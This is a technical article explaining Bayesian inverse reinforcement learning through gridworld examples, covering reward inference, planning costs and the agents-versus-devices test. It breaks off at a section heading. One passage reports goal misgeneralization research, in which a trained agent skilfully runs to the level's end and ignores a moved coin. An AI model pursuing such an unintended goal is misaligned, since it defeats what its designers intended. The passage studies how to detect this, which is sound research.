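# Scaling Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning beyond lists of reward functions

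## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number measuring how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high reward. IRL is useful when people can perform a task but cannot easily write down its goal. For example, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 measured quantities and used these to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

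Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. We can work through a small example by hand.

### States, actions and values

An agent walks across a ten-by-ten floor of square cells, one cell at a time, and an observer who sees every step wants to know where it is heading. Researchers call such a toy environment a gridworld and describe it, like most control problems, as a Markov decision process (MDP). The states are the 100 cells, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each cell after each move. On a dry floor a move north always succeeds, while on a slippery one it might carry the agent sideways one time in ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current cell and move, not on earlier ones.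 The reward function gives 1 when the agent enters its goal cell, which ends the walk, and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. The action value, or Q-value, is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. If that policy is optimal, the Q-value is usually written Q*(s, a).

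On a dry floor with γ = 0.9, a move that leaves the agent d steps from the goal has an optimal action value of 0.9 to the power d. If the agent is three cells south of the goal, stepping north therefore has a value of 0.81, and each of the other three moves has a value of about 0.656.

The discount factor γ affects whether action values can guide an agent to a distant reward. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a row of five cells with a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has any value, so the agent ignores rewards more than one step away. At γ = 1, the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later, so every action has the same value and the action values give no guidance. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

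### The inverse problem and its many answers

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem for machine learning, although control theorists had studied essentially the same question since the 1960s. In the gridworld, an agent called the demonstrator produces the demonstrations, D, a list of the states it visited and the action it took in each. The observer has D and knows the cells, the moves, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward function.

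Behavioural cloning, an alternative to IRL, simply copies the actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts the two using a driver who turns right at a junction. Cloning learns to turn right at that junction, while IRL looks for the features of the route that made turning right a good idea. If someone builds a wall across the gridworld, an agent following a copied policy may walk into it, but an observer who has inferred the reward function still knows the goal and can compute a new route.

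Behaviour rarely determines the reward function uniquely. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Many more plausible reward functions also fit the same behaviour. An agent that takes two steps north may be heading for the next cell, for one near the far wall, or away from something unpleasant in the south.

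More data does not always help identify the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which the observer already knows the whole policy. The agent keeps returning to one state, from which its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. That state may be the rewarding one, or the agent may return to it only to reach one of the other two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's original paper with the general point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified.

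Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from all the reward functions that fit the observed policy, one that separates that policy as far as possible from other policies. Linear programming can then solve the problem efficiently, but the method returns only one reward function and no information about the others that fit.

Another way to narrow the field is to restrict what a reward function may look like. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a linear combination of known features:

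r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a measured property of the state and each w is an unknown weight. Suppose some cells of the gridworld hold mud, some water and some lava. With one feature for each kind of ground, the observer has three weights to learn instead of 100 separate rewards, and a detour round one patch of mud is evidence about all the mud. However, the observer cannot learn a preference that the features don't capture, such as staying close to the wall.

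### Bayes' rule over reward functions

The Bayesian approach keeps every candidate and weighs it. Before seeing any demonstrations the observer assigns each reward function r a prior probability, p(r). The likelihood, p(D | r), is the probability that an agent with reward function r would have produced these demonstrations. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution the observer holds afterwards:

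p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

The denominator is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one.

Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors. A uniform prior, up to some maximum reward, suits an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero suits worlds where most states have almost no reward. A prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits tasks with a few valuable goals among many worthless states.

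The likelihood requires a model of how the demonstrator picks actions. A perfectly optimal demonstrator would be a brittle assumption, since one false step would rule out the true goal for good. The standard choice is the Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are more probable and no action is impossible:

p(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s

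The function on the right is a softmax. The coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well: at β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. Most work in the field treats β as known. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout and is not exploring. Under those assumptions the choices are independent of one another once the reward is given, and the likelihood of the whole record is a product of softmax terms, one for each recorded step:

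p(D | r) = ∏ₜ exp(β Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β Q*(sₜ, a′))

Suppose the walking agent has two candidate goals, one three cells north of it and one three cells east, each with a prior of one half. If β is 10, a first step north has probability 0.61 under the northern goal and 0.13 under the eastern goal. Seeing that step raises the posterior for the northern goal from 0.50 to 0.82, and a second step north raises it to 0.97. How fast the observer learns depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the first step would raise the posterior only to 0.54, because an agent that chooses so randomly might well step north even if its goal were east. If γ were 1, every move would have the same action value under either goal, so the observer would learn nothing from watching.

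The all-zero reward no longer has a special status here. It makes every action equally good, so each step has a probability of one quarter and the two steps together have a probability of about 0.06, compared with 0.39 under the northern goal. The all-zero reward still explains this walk better than the eastern goal does (0.01), as it should, because someone wandering aimlessly is more likely to take two steps north than someone trying to go east.

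The Boltzmann model is used for convenience and can be wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that it describes an agent that cannot optimise the true reward perfectly, which is different from an agent that is still learning what the reward is. If a newcomer tried several doors before finding the right one, an observer who treated each attempt as a noisy preference would be misled. Bayes' rule also works with other models of the demonstrator. Other researchers have assumed demonstrators that act optimally except for rare lapses, or that have specific biases, and each assumption gives a different likelihood.

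### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The formula above leaves something out. On a slippery floor the record also depends on where the agent happened to slide, so the full probability of the demonstrations ought to include a transition probability for every step. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out in full and then drop it:

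p(D | r) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, r) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = c ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, r)

The constant c collects all the transition probabilities. The floor is equally slippery whatever the agent is rewarded for, so c is the same for every reward function. It therefore multiplies both the likelihood and every term of the average that makes up p(D), and it cancels when Bayes' rule divides the likelihood by p(D). The probability of the starting cell cancels for the same reason.

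This holds when the observer treats the transition probabilities as fixed. They still matter because Q* depends on them. For example, whether walking along the edge of the lava is wise depends on how often the agent slips.

### From rewards to action values

The prior is over reward functions, but the likelihood depends on a reward function only through its action values. To score a single reward function, the observer must first work out how an agent with that reward function would value every action it could have taken. This requires planning, i.e. solving the MDP for that reward.

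The textbook method is value iteration. It starts with a guess for all the action values, often zero, and then sweeps through every state and action, replacing each guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q_old(s′, a′), with the sum over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′

Researchers call one such update a Bellman backup. In the gridworld, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to the moves that enter the goal. The second gives 0.9 to the moves that end next to it, and the values spread outwards from there. With a dry floor and the goal in the fifth column and eighth row, the values reach the furthest corner after thirteen sweeps and are then exact.

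With slippery floors, the values usually approach their limit without reaching it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the general guarantee that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing the error to ε takes at most about 1/(1 − γ) × log(initial error/ε) sweeps. For γ = 0.9, an initial error of 1 and a target of 0.001, the bound is 70 sweeps, or 28,000 backups over the grid's 400 state-action pairs. The bound is ten times higher at γ = 0.99, because the agent looks about ten times further ahead.

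A computer does this in a moment for 100 cells, but the result is the likelihood of only one reward function, and the calculation must be repeated for each new candidate. Current work still relies on such repeated calculations. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which allows for demonstrators with different goals, runs a smoothed version of value iteration with 100 rounds of backups on every call. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian method may have to plan thousands of times before it has a usable posterior. The reverse calculation, from action values to rewards, is much faster, and some later methods exploit that.

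### What the posterior is for

The whole posterior distribution takes a lot of computation to find, and a result by Ramachandran and Amir seems at first to suggest that it is unnecessary. They proved that an observer who wants the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the posterior, can plan for the mean reward function alone. The observer still needs the posterior to find the mean, but can then discard it.

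Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on a single estimate of the reward function: several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and real demonstrations are limited. A single estimate doesn't show how strong the evidence for it was, which is a reason to keep a distribution over reward functions.

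The full posterior matters when avoiding a bad outcome is more important than maximising the average return. Suppose a learner has to reach a goal four steps away, and a patch of unfamiliar ground lies on the second cell of the straight path. The posterior gives a 90% chance that the patch is harmless and a 10% chance that stepping on it gives a reward of −1. The straight path earns 0.64 on average and a six-step detour around the patch earns 0.59, so a learner that plans with the mean reward goes straight across. If the patch is harmful, however, the straight path earns −0.17, whereas the detour is never more than 0.14 below the best possible return. A designer who wants to be within 0.15 of the best possible return with 95% probability should therefore choose the detour, but can't work this out from the mean reward alone.

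A learner can also use the posterior to choose which demonstration to request next, which is useful when each one takes up a person's time. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use a gridworld with mud, water and lava whose rewards the learner does not know. The learner uses its current posterior to calculate how much it expects to learn from a demonstration starting in each possible cell, then requests the one it expects to learn most from.

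The details of that calculation matter. An earlier method requested demonstrations that passed through states where the demonstrator's next action was hard to predict. The same gridworld has a "jail" cell that no agent can leave. Every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks among them at random, and its next action stays unpredictable however much the learner knows. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues found that the earlier method could keep requesting demonstrations in the jail forever.

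## Scoring every reward function on a fixed list

The simplest way to compute a posterior over reward functions is enumeration. The observer writes a finite list of candidates and gives each a prior probability. For each candidate, the observer plans, calculates how likely the demonstrations would be, and multiplies that likelihood by the prior. The sum of these products is p(D), and dividing each product by p(D) gives the posterior.

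Enumeration suits situations in which the demonstrator can only want a few things. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used it to model how people guess one another's goals. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated, at various points on its path, how likely each goal was. The model planned a route to each goal and applied Bayes' rule, and its probabilities matched the ratings closely. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, both the volunteers and the model gave less probability to a goal that the gap would have made quicker to reach. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) applies the same calculation to situations that people describe in words.

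### Solving for each goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give an especially clear example because they can write almost every step as an exact formula. They wanted to know whether it makes sense to describe a system as having a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had distinguished the physical stance, which explains behaviour by mechanisms, from the intentional stance, which explains it by beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics than with a desire to reach the ground. For a program that plays go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Orseau and colleagues call a system described by its mechanisms a device and one described by its beliefs and desires an agent, and they use Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions.

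The test system is a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a walled gridworld containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The list has four reward functions. Each gives a reward of 1 for reaching one of the balloons and 0 everywhere else.

For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues solve the MDP and find which moves are optimal in each cell. In a corridor there is usually one. On open ground, if the balloon is up and to the right, moving up and moving right are equally good. They plan only once per balloon, and can then score a path of any length by looking up whether each move was optimal.

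### Counting mistakes

The model of the demonstrator is simpler than the Boltzmann policy. The agent picks an optimal action with probability 1 − ε, choosing at random if several are tied, and picks one of the other actions at random with probability ε. This is called an ε-greedy policy, although the usual version spreads ε over all the actions, including the optimal ones. Orseau and colleagues changed this because the calculation below requires every step to be clearly either a success or a mistake.

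This model treats all mistakes alike, however bad they are. A step that wastes a moment counts the same as a step into lava, which a Boltzmann demonstrator would almost never take. The advantage is that the observer does not need to know the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the Boltzmann likelihood but not the optimal actions.

Suppose there are A actions, of which exactly one is optimal in each state. Over T steps the agent takes the optimal action T₊ times and another action T₋ times. For a known error rate, the likelihood is

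(1 − ε)^T₊ × (ε/(A − 1))^T₋

The observer does not know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average this expression over every value from 0 to 1, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. The integral is a standard one, the Beta function, and the result is

p(D | r) = (1/(A − 1))^T₋ × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T₊)

Here C(T, T₊) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which T₊ of the T steps were optimal. When several actions tie for optimal, each optimal step contributes one over the number of optimal actions, and each mistake contributes one over the number of remaining actions.

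Take an agent with four possible actions, an observer who has recorded ten steps, and two candidate goals, A and B. Nine of the steps are optimal for goal A and six are optimal for goal B. The likelihoods are

Goal A: 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/330

Goal B: (1/3)⁴ × 1/11 × 1/210 = 1/187,110

Goal A is therefore favoured by 567 to 1. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the posterior for A is 99.8%.

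Averaging over ε matters a great deal. An observer who fixed ε at 0.1 would have favoured goal A by 19,683 to 1, and one who fixed it at 0.5 by only 27 to 1. The average for each goal includes its best-fitting error rate, about 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, but also many rates that fit worse.

The uniform prior on ε includes error rates above three quarters, at which the agent finds the right action less often than it would by choosing at random. This has the odd effect that steadily avoiding a goal counts as weak evidence of pursuing it. A goal for which all ten steps were mistakes has a likelihood of 1/649,539, about five times that of a goal for which two of the ten were optimal. A prior that stopped at three quarters would prevent this, but the integral would lose its simple form.

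### A rival description without goals

In the device description, the system reacts to its immediate surroundings. Orseau and colleagues define a context as the kind of cell in front of the system (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) together with the last action it took, which gives 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one action to each context, for example "turn left at a wall, otherwise keep going", and there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such devices. Devices may also act at random, with different probabilities in each context.

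Averaging over all these devices does not require a list. The prior treats the behaviour in each context as independent of the others, so the average splits into one factor per context. With a uniform prior over the action probabilities, the result depends only on state-action counts, meaning how often the system took each action in each context:

p(D | device) = ∏ (A − 1)! × T_c,1! × … × T_c,A! / (T_c + A − 1)!, with the product running over all contexts c

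T_c,i is the number of times the system took action i in context c, and T_c is the total number of visits to that context. The formula is equivalent to a rule for predicting the next action. The first time a context comes up, each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4, whatever the system did in other contexts. If the system keeps taking the same action in that context, that action's probability rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 3/6 on the third, and so on.

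This shortcut does not work for goals, because one reward function determines the optimal actions in all states at once. The observer has to plan for each goal separately, so the calculation covers hundreds of trillions of devices but only four goals.

Suppose the ten steps in the earlier example fall into five contexts, each visited twice with the same action both times. Each context contributes 3! × 2!/5! = 0.1, so the likelihood under the device description is 0.1⁵, or 1/100,000. Under the agent description, the likelihood is the average over the two goals, about 1/659. Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal prior probability, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 99%. The device description has the lower likelihood, even though the system repeated its action in every context, because it had to learn the action for each context separately, while a single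 goal predicted nine of the ten moves.

This result can reverse with more data. If the same pattern continued for 100 steps, with 90 optimal for goal A and 60 for goal B, and each of the five contexts came up 20 times with the same action each time, the device description would be favored by about 12,000 to 1. By then the counts would give nearly every move a high probability, while the agent description would still put the chance of a mistake at about one in ten.

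### The two descriptions on six paths

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along several paths and calculated how well each description fitted. They report negative log likelihoods, −ln p(D), so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the data are about 2.7 times as likely. The odds in the last column of this table follow from the difference between the two scores.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
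|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Slowly to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

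Giving every move on the circling path a probability of 1/4 would score 34.7, so the four balloons explain the path less well than guessing does. The device formula does much better because a few contexts keep recurring with the same action.

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route because it contains many more steps, and enough of them were optimal to outweigh the mistakes. The device description also fits the direct route fairly well, since going straight ahead is a simple habit.

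Neither description fits the random path well, since guessing would score 138.6, slightly better than both. Orseau and colleagues found that the best-fitting error rate was about 0.6. Random moves would produce roughly that rate, because they would have an error rate of 0.75 in cells with one optimal action and 0.5 in cells with two. The device description gets a probability of 92%, but only because the counts gave the path slightly more probability than the goals did.

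The wall-following result depends on the choice of list. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an observer might explain that path as a wish to avoid walls. They consider the reactive rule a better explanation, but the calculation did not test the alternative, because the only goals on the list were balloons. The experimenters also chose all these paths as illustrations. The paths show that the formulas behave sensibly in clear cases, but Orseau and colleagues leave open whether the results would match human judgements.

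### Goals that change midway

The agent description at first seemed to fail on the sixth path. The triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and heads for the green one. No single goal explains this well. The agent description scores 92.14 and the device description scores 64.49, which favours the device by about a trillion to 1. Yet most people would say the triangle changed its mind.

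Baker and colleagues had already encountered this problem with human observers. They compared a model in which the goal stays fixed, one in which the agent may switch goals after any action, one that allows a subgoal on the way, and a simple heuristic based only on the latest move. In their first experiment, the switching model best matched the volunteers' ratings, with a 0.25 probability of switching after each action. The higher this probability, the less weight the model gives to older moves; when it is low, they count nearly as much as recent ones.

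Orseau and colleagues used a different switching rule, taken from *Context Tree Switching* (2011), a sequence-prediction method that combines forecasts from a changing series of models. After t steps, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise redraws it from the prior. The observer can keep one weight for each goal instead of listing every possible sequence of goals. After each step, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the total weight back towards the prior. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches adds at most ln(t + 1) to the score at step t.

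With this prior, the agent description scores 30.30 on the same path and is favoured over the device description by about 700 trillion to 1. The posterior over goals also changes sensibly as the triangle moves. Several balloons remain possible after the triangle turns round, and the green one becomes clearly the most probable only after the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor.

The switching rule did not combine well with the exact average over the error rate ε. Orseau and colleagues therefore replaced the integral with 50 evenly spaced values of ε and ran the switching calculation for each, so the method used a list of error rates as well as a list of reward functions. They note that 50 values may no longer be enough after a few hundred steps.

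### Exact sums and missing goals

Once the observer has fixed the list, the prior and the model of the demonstrator, enumeration has no sampling error. Two observers who make the same choices get the same posterior. Enumeration also gives the exact probability of a one-in-a-million reward function, which a random sampler might never visit.

Enumeration also gives p(D), often called the evidence, which measures how well a whole model predicted the behaviour before the observer knew which entry on the list was right. Many sampling methods avoid calculating p(D) because it cancels when they compare two reward functions. Orseau and colleagues need it to compare agents with devices, and fixed goals with changing ones. These comparisons penalise vague models automatically, because a model that spreads its probability over many possible paths can assign only a little to the one that occurred.

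Low evidence can also be a sign that the list is incomplete. Suppose the observer in the ten-step example had left goal A off the list. Goal B, as the only candidate, would have a posterior of 100%, even though four of the ten steps were mistakes for an agent pursuing it. The likelihood under the agent description would drop from 1/659 to 1/187,110, and the device description would become more probable, at 65%. An observer who accepted this result would conclude that the agent had no goal, when its goal was missing from the list.

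The outcome also depends on how the priors treat complexity. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues consider giving each computable device a prior of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Any agent can then also be described as a device that includes a planning program, and this description is at most a fixed number of bits longer, which makes agents hard to distinguish from devices. If the prior also penalises computing time, the opposite problem appears, and everything may start to look like an agent, because devices are penalised for the time they spend planning and agents are not. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description, which is a reasonable patch but has no deeper justification.

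Another objection concerns what "the probability that a system is an agent" means. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. They treat mechanistic and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation that can both be correct for the same behaviour. On that view, a posterior of 99% for "agent" cannot mean that the system is probably an agent rather than a mechanism. It can still measure which description predicted the behaviour better, and Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and dependent on the observer. The objection applies less to the posterior over goals, which assumes from the start that the observer has chosen to describe the system as an agent.

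### Putting every square on the list

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reused the method in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021) to distinguish agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal from agents that are incompetent. In one of their experiments, they trained an agent on video game levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. An agent that blundered about would also have missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour still fits the agent description better than the device description.

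They checked this definition in an experiment that Orseau ran in a 20-by-20 gridworld, where the list of candidate goals contained every accessible square. As in *Agents and Devices*, they gave all the goals equal prior probability and averaged over ε. They did not use the switching prior.

When the goal moved and the path led to its new position, the agent description scored 10.5 and the device description 30.5. When the path led efficiently to the old position instead, the scores were 14.1 and 30. In a third case, the system started somewhere unfamiliar and moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across the route it knew. The scores were 72 and 69, which gives a 7% probability that it was an agent. The method therefore classed the system that went to the old position as goal-directed, but not the one that wandered. These cases were easy because Langosco and colleagues generated the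 paths by following shortest routes or moving at random. A trained network's paths might be less clear-cut.

The longer list did surprisingly little harm to the agent description. A uniform prior over 400 squares adds ln 400, or about 6.0, to the score of any one goal, compared with 1.4 for four balloons. A correct goal makes up the difference in three or four steps if it predicts each step with near certainty, where guessing would assign a probability of 1/4.

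Computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals, as *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) notes about its own enumeration. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two likelihoods only for the gridworld. They write that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

### Drawing the list from a prior

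A list of squares works when the goal is a place, but in general a reward function can give any number to any state, and no finite list can contain every such function. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) therefore draws a finite sample of reward functions from a continuous prior and enumerates the sample. If two sampled functions have the same optimal actions in every state, no demonstration can distinguish them under this model, so one can be dropped and its prior probability added to the other's.

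Their formula sets the prior probability of each sampled reward function in proportion to its density under the original prior. If the sample was drawn from that prior, this counts the prior twice, because likely reward functions appear more often and also receive more weight. Equal weights would reproduce the original prior. The two weightings agree only when the prior is uniform.

Melo and Lopes use the list to choose which state to ask the demonstrator about, aiming for each answer to rule out as much of the list as possible. In each state, the learner scores every action by the total posterior probability of the reward functions that make it optimal. It then asks about the state where the top action's score is lowest, updates the posterior with the demonstrator's answer, which may be wrong, and repeats the process.

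They prove that, under certain conditions, including that each reward function has exactly one optimal action in every state, the probability of settling on the wrong entry after t questions is at most N(1 − λ)^t. N is the length of the list, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how informative the questions are and how noisy the answers are. The number of questions needed for a given confidence therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. If λ were 0.2, doubling the list would mean asking three or four more questions to guarantee the same confidence.

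In the experiments, the list held 500 reward functions. The largest task was a simulated motorway with 16,875 states and five lanes, in which the driver lost 10 points for a crash, 1 for using the shoulder and 0.1 for each lane change. The learner needed about 10 questions to identify the correct reward function. In a 900-state maze with trap rooms, it needed about 20. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its only reward was at the exit, so many similarly sparse reward functions led to the same behaviour over large areas of the maze.

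These results show how efficiently a learner can search a list that contains the right answer. Melo and Lopes always included the true reward function among the 500 and gave the learner the correct error rates. An observer who draws 500 reward functions from a continuous prior has essentially no chance of drawing the true one, and so needs an entry that leads to nearly the same behaviour.

Sampled reward functions can also be used without explicitly summing over them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and four actions each, solved half of them for randomly drawn rewards, and gave the other half random policies. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether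 the policy included staying put in some state. The classifier estimates how goal-directed a policy is, but it does not produce a posterior over possible goals.

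## Why a list becomes too expensive in larger domains

Enumeration requires planning for every reward function on the list, so the total computation is the number of reward functions multiplied by the computation needed to plan for each one. These two factors grow for different reasons, and reducing one does not reduce the other.

### Counting the candidates

In the ten-by-ten gridworld, an observer who knows that the agent wants to reach a single cell needs a list of 100 reward functions. If any set of cells may be rewarding, the list grows to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The observer cannot avoid planning for each set by planning for each cell separately and adding up the results, because optimal action values don't add the way rewards do. An agent with one goal to the north and another to the south, for example, cannot walk towards both at once.

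Features shorten the list, but it still grows exponentially with the number of features. If each of d feature weights can take k values, there are k^d combinations. Five values for each of ten weights give 9,765,625 reward functions. Five values for each of the helicopter operator's 24 measured quantities would give about 6 × 10¹⁶.

### Planning for one candidate

Suppose the gridworld grows to 100 by 100 cells. With four deterministic actions per cell, one sweep of value iteration updates 40,000 action values. At a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the largest error a thousandfold can take about 687 sweeps, or some 27 million updates. Repeating this for each of the 9,765,625 reward functions in the list could take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ updates.

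Value iteration needs fewer sweeps for a single goal on a dry floor, but some problems need many more as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes a family of MDPs in which the number of sweeps needed to find the optimal policy is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)).

These figures assume that each move leads to one known cell. If transitions were dense, meaning that a move could end in any of the 10,000 cells, every update would add up 10,000 terms. The table shows how long a computer would take at a billion elementary steps per second, with five values for each weight.

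| Feature weights | Reward functions | One next state per move | Dense transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 86 seconds | 10 days |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3 days | 85 years |
| 15 | 31 billion | 27 years | 266,000 years |

Better planning algorithms help, but they still solve for one reward function at a time. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) compares the running times of current methods. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the running-time formula for a version of value iteration that samples next states gives a value about 50 times smaller than the formula for ordinary value iteration does on the dense 10,000-state problem. Adding three more feature weights would make the list 125 times longer, which would more than cancel the gain.

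The observer can also reuse earlier work. Arora and Doshi describe a method that measures the similarity between MDPs and skips solving any that closely resembles one it has already solved. Another option is to start value iteration from the solution for a similar reward function. If that makes the initial error ten times smaller, it saves about 229 of the 687 sweeps.

Continuous states make planning even harder. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six velocities, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹² states. Arora and Doshi point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. The observer then has a grid over states and another over reward weights, and their sizes multiply.

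### When the observer must explore

An observer who does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them by trying actions, but one round of exploration can be used for the whole list. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that first explores without any reward function and can then find near-optimal policies for as many reward functions as the user supplies.

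The amount of exploration needed depends on how many reward functions the learner must be able to plan for. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) consider episodes of H steps in an MDP with S states and A actions, where the final policy must come within ε of the best expected return. For a fairly small set of possible reward functions, fixed in advance, the leading term in the number of episodes is H³SA/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. Allowing any reward function raises it to H³S²A/ε², and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The increase is a factor of S, which is 10,000 in the 100-by-100 grid. After exploring, the learner still has to plan separately for each reward function.

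Many IRL methods interleave the two stages, adjusting a reward function in an outer loop and running reinforcement learning in an inner loop to find a policy that does well under it. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy et al., 2024) uses a binary tree to show how much computation the inner loop can require. At each step the agent goes left or right, and the demonstrator always goes left, reaching the only leaf with a true reward. While the outer loop is still adjusting the reward function, it may also place a reward on another leaf. The learner can find that reward only by going there, so it may have to try every path. A tree with 20 levels of choices has about a million leaves, and one with 30 has about a billion.

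Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues had proved a general version of this result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the worst case, standard IRL methods need at least on the order of A^T interactions, where T is the number of steps, to reduce the gap between their performance and the demonstrator's to half the maximum possible return.

The tree is an extreme case because no two paths meet. The small gridworld has about a trillion possible 20-step action sequences but only 100 cells, so a learner that records what it finds in each cell doesn't need to try every sequence.

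Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by restarting the learner from states that the demonstrator visited. The number of interactions per round then grows only polynomially with T, although small errors can add up to a loss proportional to T². Restarting is easy in a simulator, but Wu and colleagues note that a real robot can't be placed in mid-air halfway through a backflip. Their alternative is to assume that unfamiliar actions have low value. In the tree, the learner has never seen the demonstrator go right, so it gives that action the lowest possible value and goes left without searching. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and Wu, 2024) justifies this kind of shortcut by showing that the inner loop only has to find a policy that competes with the demonstrator's, rather than the best policy for the current reward function.

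These shortcuts suit a learner whose only goal is to match the demonstrator, but a Bayesian observer needs to know what the demonstrator turned down. If a candidate reward function places a large reward on the right of the tree, the demonstrator's choice to go left is evidence against it. An observer who assumed that the right-hand branch was worthless would miss this evidence.

### Rewards between the entries

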